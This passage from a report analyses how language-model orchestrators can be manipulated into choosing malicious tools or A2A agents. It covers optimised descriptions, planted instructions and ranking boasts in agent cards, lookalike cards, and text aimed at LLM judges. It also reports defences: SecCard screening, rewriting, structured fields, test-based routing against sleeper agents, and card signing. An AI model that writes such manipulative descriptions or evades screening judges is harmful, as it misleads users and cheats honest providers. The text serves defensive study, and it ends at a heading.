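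Dai and colleagues report much stronger transfer, and to newer models. Their attack starts from a genuine tool's description and tries to get a fake tool chosen in its place. After each attempt, the optimising model receives the result (whether the chooser picked the genuine tool, the fake one, an unrelated one or none), examples of earlier successes and failures, and a score for how natural the text reads. It makes bolder changes until something works, then smaller ones. Optimising one description took about four and a half minutes.

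The fake tool's descriptions were optimised against Llama 3.3 70B. With ten tools on offer, that model chose the fake tool in 89% of cases on one collection of tools and 88% on another. With twenty, the rate was 80% on both. Given the same descriptions, GPT-5 chose the fake tool in 92% and 90% of cases, and Qwen3.8-27B, a model from 2026, did so in 75% on both collections. The average over four models not used in the optimisation was 82%.

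Dai and colleagues also ran ToolHijacker on these models. It won 81% and 89% on GPT-5 and 72% and 62% on Qwen3.8, so the weakness is not limited to the models of 2024. But none of the four studies covers the largest models of 2026.

The headline figures need the arithmetic from earlier. In most of these trials only one of the ten tools was a genuine match for the request, and the others were fillers drawn at random. The fake tool therefore had one real rival, and its fair share was 50% rather than 10%. The simplest version of the search, which only rephrased descriptions, won 40%. Dai and colleagues then added more genuine rivals:

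| Genuine rivals | Fair share | Share won by the fake tool | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 89% | about 8 |
| 2 | 33% | 79% | about 8 |
| 3 | 25% | 76% | about 9 |

The attack's success rate seems to have fallen because there were more rivals to beat, while the wording's advantage over each rival stayed about the same. This reading relies on the last column, which assumes that every lost request went to a genuine rival. Dai and colleagues list the falling rate as a limitation of their attack. In a crowded market the rate would be lower still, but the gain over a fair share would be larger. The attacker can also add more fake tools. When three fake tools competed with one genuine tool, the fakes together won 95% of requests.

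### What the tested defences achieved

Besides the neutral rewriting in ToolTweak, the four groups tried three kinds of protection: retraining the model, scanning the text, and asking people.

Shi and colleagues tested two models, StruQ and SecAlign, that had been retrained to ignore instructions inside data. The gradient-free version of ToolHijacker still got the attacker's tool selected for between 90% and nearly 100% of requests. They attribute this to the planted text reading as a description of the tool rather than as a foreign command. This fits the distinction between instructions and persuasion, since training a model to ignore sellers' instructions does not train it to doubt their claims.

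Scanners gave contradictory results. One common test measures perplexity, or how surprising a language model finds a text, on the theory that tampering makes text odd. In Shi and colleagues' trials, it missed all of the gradient-free descriptions, and a stricter variant missed six of the seven malicious listings (86%) in the small library. Sneh and colleagues found that ToolTweak's descriptions were on average less surprising than the honest ones but much longer, and that perplexity and length together separated most of them.

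Dai and colleagues, by contrast, found ToolHijacker easy to detect. A language model prompted to look for malicious descriptions flagged 85% and 79% of ToolHijacker's listings on their two collections. The text aimed at the model making the choice still contained blunt orders, which the earlier detectors had not been built to detect. The same language model flagged none of Dai and colleagues' own descriptions, and none of their five detectors flagged more than 6% of them. They dropped a sixth detector because it flagged every honest description too.

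People did no better at spotting optimised descriptions. Dai and colleagues asked 20 raters to rank sets of six descriptions from most to least suspicious, so a higher score means less suspicion. Honest descriptions averaged 4.03, optimised ones 4.00 and ToolHijacker's 2.68. With so few raters, the study could have missed a modest difference. In Wang and colleagues' study, judging models flagged manipulated descriptions less often (0% to 5%) than the originals (10%). Checkers built for agent cards also have difficulty telling the two apart.

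### From tools to agents

An agent card gives an attacker at least as much room as a tool listing. The attacker can fill its example requests with text that resembles users' queries, as the retrieval part of a ToolHijacker description must. If an orchestrator puts these fields into a model's context, the selection step is almost exactly the same as in the tool experiments. Whether the retrieval step is also the same depends on how each registry searches, which A2A does not specify.

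Tool users also have some protection that the traveller's assistant may lack. In MCP, someone normally has to install a server before the model can choose it, and Dai and colleagues note that many programs show the user the tool's description and ask for confirmation before calling it. An orchestrator that searches a registry in the middle of a booking can skip both steps.

Other differences could weaken the effect. The tools in these tests differed in little except their text. Wang and colleagues had paid services in mind, but price played no part in the choice. For a traveller with a limit of 300 euros, a real difference of 80 euros in the fare might outweigh any wording. None of the studies gave the model a record of past results either, so they can't show whether a history of failed bookings would cancel out a good description.

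The tests also end when the model makes its choice. An orchestrator could ask three agents for a quote before it commits, or drop one that returns nonsense. These exchanges give the orchestrator chances to correct a bad choice, but they also give a dishonest agent more chances to persuade, since the model reads more of the agent's text with every reply.

The effect very probably has the same direction in agent selection, because there too a model weighs candidates' claims about themselves, but its size may differ. The eightfold advantage over each rival comes from contests where the model had almost nothing but the wording to judge by, and a market with visible prices and track records could reduce it considerably. If an orchestrator sees only the agent cards, there is little reason to expect a smaller advantage.

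## Screening descriptions before the choice is made

People who blame the model that reads the cards have proposed two kinds of defence. The first puts a checker in front of the orchestrator to block manipulative cards. The second keeps every candidate but changes what the orchestrator reads about them, or has it choose by something other than text. Researchers have tested both kinds, but have tested only the checker on agent cards.

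### How SecCard inspects a card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues designed SecCard, a checker for A2A cards. It runs after the orchestrator fetches a card and before any of the card's text enters the orchestrator's context.

Screening starts with a format check. A small program parses the file and confirms that all eight required fields are present. This removes error pages and unrelated files but hardly hinders an attacker.

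SecCard then applies fixed rules. It gathers all the text in the card, replaces characters that imitate Latin letters with the real letters, and looks for seven kinds of warning sign:

- wording that gives orders or poses as a system message
- superlatives, comparisons with rivals and unsupported performance figures
- mentions of risky powers, such as moving money or reading passwords
- suspicious web addresses
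- invisible or misleading characters
- unusually long descriptions
- skills that share little vocabulary with the agent's description

Each sign adds points to a severity score. A card with fewer than 3 points counts as benign, one with 3 to 7 as suspicious, and one with 8 or more as malicious. One weak sign isn't enough to flag a card, but several together or a single critical sign can be enough. The rules give the same result every time, and instructions in a card can't override them because no language model is involved. But the rules only match patterns and can't identify the purpose of a sentence.

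For that, SecCard uses a judge, a separate language model with no tools and no memory of other cards. The judge receives the fields that could influence an orchestrator, enclosed in markers that label them as untrusted, and returns one of the same three verdicts. A planted instruction might still mislead the judge, but it can't send data or delegate tasks, so the worst outcome is a wrong verdict.

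The rules and the judge can give a card different ratings. One real card for a cryptocurrency agent included, in the middle of ordinary marketing text, a statement that the agent should be the top recommendation. The rules rated the card suspicious because it combined superlatives with an unsupported accuracy figure. The judging models classified the statement as an attempt to steer the choice and rated the card malicious. SecCard has no formula for combining the two verdicts, and leaves operators to decide whether to block a suspicious card, send it to a person or let it through.

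### Ten kinds of manipulation

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort the manipulations they want to catch by the attacker's aim.

| Aim | Type | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate selection | Indirect injection | Puts instructions for the orchestrator in the card |
| | Ranking manipulation | Inflates the agent's standing with superlatives, comparisons or unsupported figures |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Addresses the checker and asks for a good verdict |
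| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from what the agent does |
| | Skill chaining | Lists skills that look harmless singly but are dangerous in combination |
| | Out-of-context skills | Lists skills that don't fit the agent's purpose, such as a weather agent that trades cryptocurrency |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with unusual characters |
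| | Context pollution | Buries harmful text in irrelevant material |
| | URL pivot | Sends the orchestrator to an unexpected address |
| | Metadata gaps | Leaves fields missing, vague or contradictory |

The design uses mainly the rules to detect the four evasion types, and the judge to detect the types that depend on meaning. It uses both to detect out-of-context skills.

### What the judges caught

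The group tested nine models as judges on three sets of cards. For the first, they made ten altered copies of each of 60 benign real cards, one for each type of manipulation, which gave 600 manipulated cards and 60 untouched ones. For the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 manipulative cards from scratch, ranging from blatant to subtle. The third consisted of 310 cards from public websites, of which two people had labelled 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious by hand.

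The table gives each judge's recall (the share of bad cards it caught) and false-positive rate (the share of good cards it flagged). All figures except the times are percentages.

| Judge | Recall, altered cards | False positives, untouched cards | Recall, synthetic cards | Recall, real cards | False positives, real cards | Seconds per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 1.7 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
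| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3 | 6.7 | 86.5 | 100 | 28.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0 | 5.0 | 81.5 | 96.4 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0 | 15.0 | 81.9 | 100 | 45.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3 | 15.0 | 73.8 | 85.7 | 17.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 82.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2 | 26.7 | 63.5 | 96.4 | 44.0 | 8.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 56.8 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 100 | 46.5 | 15.9 |
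| Mistral Nemo 12B | 33.7 | 5.0 | 25.8 | 96.4 | 14.9 | 8.3 |

These results cover only the judge. The group did not score the rules or the whole pipeline, so it is unknown how much the rules would add.

GPT-5.5 did best on the altered cards, but its false-positive rate of 1.7% is only one card in 60, so the true rate could be as high as about 9%. A better estimate is 5.0%, because it wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign real cards.

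The recall figures for altered and synthetic cards may be slightly too low for an operator who blocks suspicious cards as well as malicious ones. The group counted a card they had labelled malicious as caught only when the judge also called it malicious.

Which model judges cards best depends on the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite misjudged seven of the 310 real cards, missing five bad ones and flagging two good ones, while GPT-5.5 misjudged 17. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed nearly a third of the altered cards, so it looks better suited to today's ordinary cards than to cards from determined attackers.

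Most judges caught exaggerated ranking claims much less often than open instructions. Among the altered cards, GPT-5.4-mini caught 98% of those with instructions and 52% of those with exaggerated claims. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 100% and 75%, and Phi-4 caught 67% and 17%. GPT-5.5 caught all the altered cards of both kinds, but only 86% of the synthetic cards with ranking claims.

Honest sellers boast too, so a judge has to decide how much boasting is too much. General strictness doesn't seem to solve this, since Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged nearly half of the good real cards and still missed 35% of the altered cards with inflated claims.

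A judge is also a language model reading an attacker's text, so it can have the same weakness as the orchestrator it protects. When altered cards contained text aimed at the judge, GPT-5.5 caught 97% of them, Llama 3.1 48% and Mistral Nemo 20%.

### What screening costs when bad cards are rare

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, but if nearly all cards are good, most of the flagged ones will be good too. Let p be the share of cards that are bad, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of flagged cards that are really bad is then

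rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a registry holds 100,000 cards and 1 in 1,000 is bad. If GPT-5.5 screened them with the same error rates it had on real cards, it would flag about 89 of the 100 bad cards and 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 1.8% of the flagged cards would be bad, so a reviewer would read about 57 cards for each bad one found. That share would be about 10% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

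GPT-5.5 did much better than this in the study, where 64% of the cards it flagged were bad, because 9% of the real cards in that collection were bad. If only 1 in 1,000 cards were bad, its false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.09%, or about one good card in 1,100, for half of its flags to be right. A sample of 282 good cards is too small to measure a rate that low.

The recall is also uncertain. It was measured on 28 real cards, only one of which the annotators labeled malicious. From sampling error alone, the true figure could be between roughly 72% and 98%.

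Screening could still be worthwhile. In the example, it would reduce the share of bad cards from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000 of those that pass. Whether this justifies the false alarms depends on what happens to flagged cards. If the traveller's assistant found 20 honest flight-booking agents and dropped every flagged one, it would lose one on average with GPT-5.5 as the judge and nine with Claude Haiku 4.5. The traveller could probably still book her flight, but an honest company whose agent was dropped could lose all its business from every orchestrator that used the same judge.

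Screening also takes time. GPT-5.5 would need about 88 seconds to read 20 cards one after another. An operator could run the checks in parallel, or store each verdict and recheck a card only when it changes. Rechecking guards against hijacked domains.

### From flagged cards to actual choices

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured whether a judge flagged a card, but did not test whether the card would have led an orchestrator to choose that agent. The judges may have caught some cards that would never have won a task and missed others that would have won many. The attackers in these tests also did not revise their cards after seeing the judge's verdicts, as real attackers could. A recall of 97% therefore does not mean that SecCard would prevent 97% of bad choices.

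*Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured which packaged skills models chose after screening. The manipulated text contained no instructions and only made one skill look like the closest match to the request. It raised that skill's share of choices from 15.2% to 63.5%. Two ready-made filters for prompt injection cut the share to about 47%, but also blocked 26.5% and 37.5% of ordinary inputs. Five language models acting as inspectors let through 82.9% of the manipulated inputs on average, and human reviewers blocked only 2.9%.

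The attacker in that study also supplied part of the user's request, through prompts published for reuse. Someone selling flights usually can't do this, so the attack may be stronger than one that uses only a card. But the filters' false alarms don't depend on the attack, and they show that a tool built to catch instructions can hurt honest sellers while doing little against subtler text.

### Giving the chooser less to be swayed by

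An operator can rewrite all listings instead of removing suspicious ones. When Sneh and colleagues tested neutral rewriting, it removed much, but not all, of the advantage of optimised tool descriptions.

They also checked whether rewriting spread the choices more evenly over the five competing tools. It did in 88% of cases on DeepSeek and 60% on Qwen 2.5, but in only 42% on Llama 3.1. An even split is the right goal only if the tools are equally good. A flight-booking agent that really has lower fares should be chosen more often, and a model told to remove promotional language might remove this fact along with the boasts. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because the tools did the same job. Rewriting takes one more model call per description, but a registry could do it once and store the result.

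Wang's test of separate fields for abilities and limits included further comparisons that help explain why GPT-5.4-nano's choices improved. These are the shares of trials in which nano chose the tool that could do the job:

| Listing format | Praise on the incapable tool | No praise |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 49% | 84% |
| Separate fields | 75% | 88% |

Without the praise, nano did almost as well with prose as with fields. So removing the praise would account for about 35 points of the improvement, and switching to fields would add only about four more. Wang obtained the 84% in a different part of the study, though with the same requests and limits. GPT-5.4-mini made no mistakes in either format without the praise.

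The case for fields is then mostly practical. With fields, a registry can ignore everything else the seller writes, whereas removing praise from prose requires someone to decide sentence by sentence what counts as praise.

Fields also made nano less sensitive to the order of the listings, cutting the gap between first and second place from 71 points to 20. Wang recommends shuffling the order as well. According to *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of tool choice, shuffling removes a model's preference for a position but not its preference for a particular tool.

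Fields made most tasks easier, but some more than others. Nano chose the right tool in 95% of trials for sending email, but in only 70% for handling large files. The file limits, unlike the email limits, were in different units from the request, so it would probably help if registries chose units that match users' requests.

An orchestrator could choose flight-booking agents this way only if A2A cards had new fields, because the standard card has none for fares, routes or booking limits. Qiao and colleagues suggest standardising card formats to reduce bias but have not tested the idea. Good agents could lose out here too, because an agent's unusual skill at rebooking passengers after a cancellation won't help it get chosen if the registry has no field for that skill.

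### Choosing by test results

The most radical proposal is ANTAP, the router in *Linguistic Firewall*, which chooses agents by their test results instead of their descriptions. The slowest part of its calculation depends only on the test questions, so the platform does it once. Adding an agent then requires only that agent's test results and one multiplication.

Choosing an agent then takes 27 milliseconds, compared with 428 for the text-reading router that Alsheich and colleagues used for comparison. In the AutoGen test with the dummy agent, the system answered 65.1% of the MMLU exam questions correctly with ANTAP and 46.3% with EmbedLLM. In a separate test with 19 agents, ANTAP chose the malicious one 0.46% of the time.

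The text-reading router was a weak baseline. It ran on a version of Llama 3.2 with only three billion parameters, far smaller than the models many companies would use. It chose the malicious agent about 75% of the time in the main experiment but only 25%, close to chance, in a later series with five agents, and the paper does not explain the difference. ANTAP's immunity to wording doesn't depend on this comparison, but its advantage over a good text-reading router could be much smaller than in the headline figures.

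Alsheich and colleagues also tested sleeper agents, which behave normally until a request contains a hidden trigger. ANTAP sent them between 0.3% and 2.4% of the triggered requests, while the text-reading router sent them 73% to 79%. Half of the questions in ANTAP's test set related to the trigger, so its tests had already exposed the bad behaviour. When the researchers left those questions out, ANTAP still sent the sleepers less than 5% of the triggered requests, probably because they were poor at ordinary work too. They answered about 33% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 71% for the best honest agent. The experiment doesn't show that ANTAP would defend against capability cloaking by a highly competent agent with an untested trigger.

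A last experiment used harmful requests, which a good router should send to an agent that refuses them. ANTAP sent 54.6% of them to agents that complied, according to the paper's table, or 64.8%, according to its text. Either way, more than half went to the wrong agent, although ANTAP had only 32 examples to learn from here. By the table's figures, it still did better than the other two routers.

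The main drawback is having to test every agent before it can work. In one comparison, using 100 test questions instead of 1,000 lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 60.7%, although the malicious agent gained nothing from the change. The exam questions used for testing and for measuring accuracy came from the same collection, so the results show how well ANTAP works when future requests closely resemble its tests, not how well it handles more varied requests such as bookings.

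A platform would also have to keep testing, because an A2A provider runs its agent on its own server and can replace it the day after it passes. Alsheich and colleagues ran the agents on their own computer, so they knew that nothing had changed between the test and the experiment. In a fast-growing market, the wait for tests could exclude more good newcomers than the strictest judge in the SecCard study did.

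### Whether a stronger model is enough

Waiting for better models may give operators judges that catch more altered cards, but not always fairer ones. The three small open models caught fewer than two thirds of the altered cards, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite caught more than 90%. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also wrongly flagged 25.9% of the good real cards, compared with only 0.7% for the older and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All nine judges had the same prompt, so part of this gap may come from how each model interpreted the word "suspicious". An operator could probably narrow the gap by adjusting the prompt and testing the judge on cards with known labels.

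The evidence on models that make the choice is less encouraging. Dai and colleagues optimised tool descriptions on an older model, and these worked at least as well on GPT-5. Newer models may resist such descriptions better, but an operator would have to test this on real listings, because a model that scores higher on reasoning tests might still prefer the more flattering description.

No reader, however good, can tell from an agent's description alone whether a plausible claim is true. GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the altered cards with deceptive skills, but the researchers had written the deceptive text themselves, and the model judged the cards without seeing any agent at work. It recognised wording that looked deceptive, and a false claim to serve Oslo can be worded exactly like a true one.

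## The view that agents must prove who they are

An impostor can copy a real company's agent card word for word, change the network address and publish the copy. Reading the two descriptions more carefully won't expose the fake, because they are identical. People who put identity first therefore want each card cryptographically tied to its publisher, and want the orchestrator to check that tie before it compares agents' skills.

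*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for an open network of agents, states the view bluntly: "Without verified identity, every other security property is built on air." A low fare or a good record helps the traveller only if the agent that gets her booking is the one that offered the fare or earned the record. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes cryptographic identity the main basis for trusting an agent, because an attacker who lacks the private key can't forge a signature. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares an agent card to a business card, because anyone can print one that says they are a doctor.

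Three weeks after Google announced A2A, Huang and Habler's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (2025) listed two impersonation threats: an attacker posing as a legitimate agent and a server posing as a trusted company's. It rated both as high risks, based on expert judgement rather than measurement. That December, Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025) predicted that forged agent cards would become routine, because cards are easy to forge and there is no central registry to check them against.

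### Finding one card among near-copies

The main experimental evidence is the lookalike test in *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for A2A systems presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. A language model wrote complete cards for invented agents, then made copies of each card with one small change per copy. Some copies had a letter in the name, the description or a skill replaced by a near-identical letter from another alphabet. Others had a different version number or technical setting, and one had a different network address. A model then read the cards and had to choose one by number.

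Li and colleagues counted the attack as successful whenever the model failed to pick the genuine card. Averaged over five models, the attack succeeded in 82.0% of travel cases, 81.6% of healthcare cases and 82.8% of finance cases, with 100 cases in each field.

With one genuine card and ten altered ones, a random choice would be wrong 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. (The paper's text describes ten altered cards, but its printed instructions show ten cards in all and list nine alterations, which would make the figure 90%.) The models did better than chance, finding the genuine card about 18% of the time, roughly twice as often as random guessing would. The attack success rate therefore measures how often a model fails to pick out one particular card among many near-copies, and it is high mostly because there were so many copies.

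It also doesn't measure how many tasks an attacker would capture. Only one of the nine listed alterations changes the address the orchestrator sends the task to. A model that picked any of the others would still have contacted the genuine agent, unless the altered setting made the request fail. Li and colleagues don't report which copies the models chose, but if the wrong choices were spread evenly over the nine, only about 9% of tasks would have gone to a different address.

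It is also unclear whether the models reasoned badly. The basic instructions were to choose a card that could do the task, and nearly all the copies were described as doing it equally well. A sensible buyer might even prefer the copy with the higher version number. Li and colleagues also wrote stricter instructions, which warn of near-duplicates and tell the model to check signatures, secure addresses and registries. But the card template has no signature field and its addresses don't use the secure form, so even a genuine card would fail these checks. The paper doesn't report results separately for the two sets of instructions.

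The test does support the identity view on a narrower point. A card's text often doesn't contain the information needed to tell an original from a copy, so a better reader would not solve the problem.

### Differences between models, and the number of copies

Li and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 as consistently vulnerable. Grok 4 did best, though it also failed in some cases. One good model can greatly lower the average failure rate of five. If one model had failed half the time, which is no better than guessing, the other four would need to have failed 90% of the time to give an average of 82%. All five models date from 2024 or 2025. The benchmark's public code, SaFo-Lab's *A2ASecBench*, includes 100 lookalike cases and lets anyone test their own systems, so the test can be repeated on current models.

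The group also tried the attack on the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), another open standard in which agents publish descriptions of themselves, and it succeeded 98% of the time. The models did worse than if they had guessed, so something about the altered descriptions, or their place in the list, apparently made the models more likely to choose them.

An appendix reports results for different numbers of lookalikes. The last column of the table below gives κ, the odds multiplier for the genuine card. The models favoured the genuine card over the average copy where κ is above 1, and favoured the copies where it is below 1.

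| Lookalikes | Attack success | Blind choice | κ of the genuine card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 87% | 83% | 0.7 |
| 7 | 95% | 88% | 0.4 |
| 10, main test | 82% | 91% | 2.2 |
| 10, appendix | 99% | 91% | 0.1 |

Li and colleagues take the rise from 76% to 95% as a sign that a few more fake copies make discovery fail almost every time. Guessing would produce about two thirds of that rise, since each added copy is one more wrong answer. The rest suggests a mild preference for the copies.

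With ten lookalikes, the attack's success rate differs between the main test and the appendix, at 99% in one and 82% in the other, even though both are supposed to use the same setting. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but one possible reason is that the appendix used a single weak model.

The order of the cards may also have mattered. In the appendix, the attack succeeded 87% of the time when the model ranked its top three cards and 38% when it ranked its top five. If success means that the genuine card was missing from the ranking, that card came fourth or fifth about half the time, compared with 18% by chance. This could happen if the genuine card always appeared in the same place in the list, and Li and colleagues don't mention shuffling. The ANP percentages in the appendix are consistent with as few as 16 trials.

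The group recommends that A2A cryptographically bind an agent's identity and capabilities to its card, but did not test whether this would help. They tried one defence, an NVIDIA guardrail product, against four other attacks but not against lookalike cards.

### How signing works

Semgrep noted that A2A had supported signed cards since version 0.3. For version 1.0, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the procedure, which for Example Flights would go like this:

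1. The company takes its card, leaves out the `signatures` field and certain fields that only hold default values, and puts the rest into canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the same data. Field names go in alphabetical order, and unnecessary spaces disappear.
2. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key (`kid`). The header may also give a web address where clients can find the public key (`jku`).
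3. It signs the header and the card together with its private key.
4. It puts the header and the signature into the `signatures` field and publishes the card.
5. The traveller's assistant downloads the card and gets the public key, either from the address in the header or from its own store of trusted keys.
6. The assistant rebuilds the canonical form from the card it received and checks the signature against it.

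In symbols, if H is the header and C the canonical card, the company computes

s = Sign(private key, b(H) . b(C))

where b turns data into plain letters and digits and the dot is an ordinary full stop. The assistant then computes Verify(public key, s, b(H) . b(C)) and gets yes or no. C covers every field except the signatures, including the network address.

The canonical form is necessary because two programs can write the same card differently. The invented card for Example Flights began with its name, but its canonical form begins like this:

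```
{"capabilities":{"streaming":true},"defaultInputModes":["text/plain"],...
```

An agent card needs an agreed form because a harmless change in spacing would otherwise break its signature. Even then, the rules on default values can cause trouble. If a company explicitly states that its agent doesn't stream, that entry has to stay, but an empty list of protocol extensions has to be removed. A client that applies these rules incorrectly will reject a genuine card.

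Signing helps only if companies sign their cards and clients check the signatures. In AG2, a framework for building agents, these are separate settings, and AG2's *Card Signing* describes both as optional. A company can therefore sign its card for clients that never check the signature. Software support for version 1.0 of A2A also arrived unevenly. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the JavaScript toolkit reached general release on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification froze.

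### Whose key it is

A signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the card, but the assistant still needs a reason to think the key belongs to Example Flights. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* makes this point for operators, who must decide which signers to accept, where to get keys, which algorithms to allow and how to handle revoked keys.

An attacker can exploit the key's address because whoever writes the card also writes the header containing that address. He can sign the card with his own key and give an address on his own server. The assistant would then fetch his key and find that it matches the signature. The specification's verification steps don't include a check that the address belongs to the company named on the card, so a careful developer has to add one.

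The assistant has to trust whoever controls the company's domain if it accepts only keys from there, or whoever filled the store if it uses a store of known keys. Huang and Habler prefer decentralised identifiers, which are names whose holders prove control with a private key. These reduce dependence on domains, but the assistant still has to learn which identifier belongs to Example Flights.

Whether a signature protects against a hijacked domain depends on where the assistant gets the key. The second kind of attacker that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe could take over the company's web server and replace its card. If the assistant fetches the key from that server, the attacker can replace the key too and sign the new card correctly. But the check fails if the assistant already holds the company's old public key and the attacker hasn't stolen the matching private key. The attacker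 could also publish the card unsigned, which works on any client that accepts unsigned cards.

Remembering old keys can make an honest company that changes its key look just like a hijacker. The specification lets a card carry several signatures, so a company can sign with both its old and new keys during a changeover, unless it has lost the old one.

Huang and Habler also suggest a public log of cards, modelled on the existing logs for website certificates. Agents could look up a card there before trusting it. A company could also watch the log for cards it never published under its name, and so discover an impostor that no client had noticed.

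### Logging in

A2A handles login separately from card signing. In production, agents must use encrypted connections, normally through TLS, the technology behind secure web addresses. The specification recommends that a client check the server's TLS certificate with a trusted certificate authority, an organisation that confirms who controls a domain. The assistant can then confirm that it has reached the domain in the address, but not that the domain belongs to the company the traveller has in mind.

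Most of the login methods on a card prove the client's identity to the provider. With OAuth, for instance, an authorisation server gives the client a token, a pass with limited rights. The client gets this token outside A2A and sends it with its requests, and the provider must check it each time. This protects Example Flights from unauthorised customers, but it doesn't help the assistant recognise Example Flights.

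In mutual TLS, each side presents a certificate, so each can verify the other. *A2A security*, a guide from Tyk, which sells software for managing network interfaces, contrasts this kind of arrangement with older systems in which a central server controls access. Between agents, each pair has to establish its own trust. Mutual TLS still requires each side to know which certificate to expect.

Login can make a lookalike more dangerous. A copied card can ask for the same login as the genuine one, and an orchestrator with weak checks might send it a token meant for the real company. Semgrep points out that A2A doesn't require tokens to expire quickly and doesn't limit a payment token to one transaction, so a stolen token could stay useful for some time. An altered card could also drop a login requirement, as AG2's documentation warns.

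### Letting the platform vouch for its agents

Inside one company, the platform that runs the agents can prove who they are. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, reports that agents are usually treated as workloads (running programs) rather than as users. Agents are short-lived and replaceable, so a password for each one makes little sense. SPIFFE is a standard for naming workloads, and a program called SPIRE issues certificates that prove the names.

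The software company Red Hat has applied this to agent cards in Kagenti, an open-source project. Kagenti runs on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Each agent's SPIFFE name records the company's trust domain, the part of the system where the agent runs, and the account it runs under.

When an agent starts, a helper program gets a certificate from SPIRE and uses the matching private key to sign the card. The signature includes the full chain of certificates, so the checker doesn't have to fetch a key from an address the card supplies. The checker validates the chain against the company's trusted root certificates, reads the agent's name from the certificate, and compares it with the name the company approved for that card. If a program under a different account publishes a copy of the payment agent's card, the names won't match.

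Companies can introduce the check gradually. In audit mode, Kagenti records a mismatch but still trusts the card. In strict mode, it marks the card as untrusted and can cut off most of the agent's network traffic. Red Hat also wants to use mutual TLS to control which agents may call which others. For example, only approved finance agents could reach the payment agent.

Red Hat describes this as work in progress and gives no test results. It also acknowledges that someone who breaks into the company's build system could put an altered card inside a legitimate agent, and the names would still match. To close this gap, Red Hat is exploring a further signature from the build system, which would force an attacker to compromise both signatures.

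A larger limitation for the traveller is that the approach relies on root certificates that everyone involved already trusts. A company can arrange this for its own agents, and perhaps for close partners, but the traveller's assistant is choosing among unfamiliar agents that have no trusted root in common.

### One lookalike and four versions of it

Suppose Example Flights publishes a signed card at `flights.example`, and an attacker wants to divert its bookings. Whether the assistant detects the attacker depends on what the attacker publishes and what information the assistant already has.

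| The attacker's card | What happens |
|---|---|
| A copy with his network address and the company's old signature | The check fails, because the card has changed |
| The same copy with no signature | It passes only if the assistant accepts unsigned cards |
| A copy he has signed himself, with the key on his own server | It passes unless the assistant knows the company's key or compares the domains |
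| His own card at `flights-europe.example`, with his own key | It passes every check |

The last card passes because nothing in it is forged. The attacker owns the similar domain, so a certificate authority will give him a certificate for it, and his signature is valid. The assistant has correctly established that the owner of `flights-europe.example` published the card, but it would be wrong to assume that this owner is Example Flights.

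Signatures would probably have stopped nearly every lookalike in A2ASecBench if the genuine cards had been signed and the assistant's software had known which keys to expect. Each copy differed from the original by at least one character, so it would have failed the signature check. But if the attacker had signed the copies and the assistant hadn't known whose key to expect, signatures would have made little difference.

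The stricter instructions in A2ASecBench tell the model to keep only the card with the best-established origin when two names differ by only a character or two, or when the agents share at least 80% of their capabilities. This could catch a lookalike on a similar domain, as long as the genuine card is also on the list. However, legitimate flight-booking agents have much the same capabilities, so the rule could remove a new competitor just because an older company's origin is better established.

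Identity checks are most useful when the assistant already knows whom it is looking for. If the traveller has booked with Example Flights before, the assistant can compare the card with the key it stored last time. If she names a company the assistant has never dealt with, someone has to connect the name to a domain or a key. In InterSAGE, a registry does this and signs each agent's identity. If she only asks for a cheap flight to Oslo, the assistant has no particular company to verify.

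## The view that a directory should vouch for agents

If the traveller asks for any cheap flight to Oslo, her assistant may have only a few seconds to judge companies it has never dealt with. It can't inspect their finances or make trial bookings. Supporters of this view want a registry to vet each agent once, before listing it, and to return only agents that passed when an assistant searches.

One argument for this view is that a registry can spread the cost of checking an agent across many bookings. If a thorough check of a booking agent costs 200 euros, nobody would pay that to buy one 300-euro ticket, but over 10,000 bookings the registry would spend two cents on each.

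*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out that manipulated discovery succeeds before the chosen agent starts work, so the usual checks on running agents come too late. It argues that later monitoring cannot fully repair a network that has admitted an impostor as a trusted member, though it accepts that a properly admitted agent may still misbehave.

A directory can also list agents without vetting them. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) treat finding agents and vetting them as separate requirements for an open network. Published designs differ a good deal in how much vetting they include.

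### Four designs

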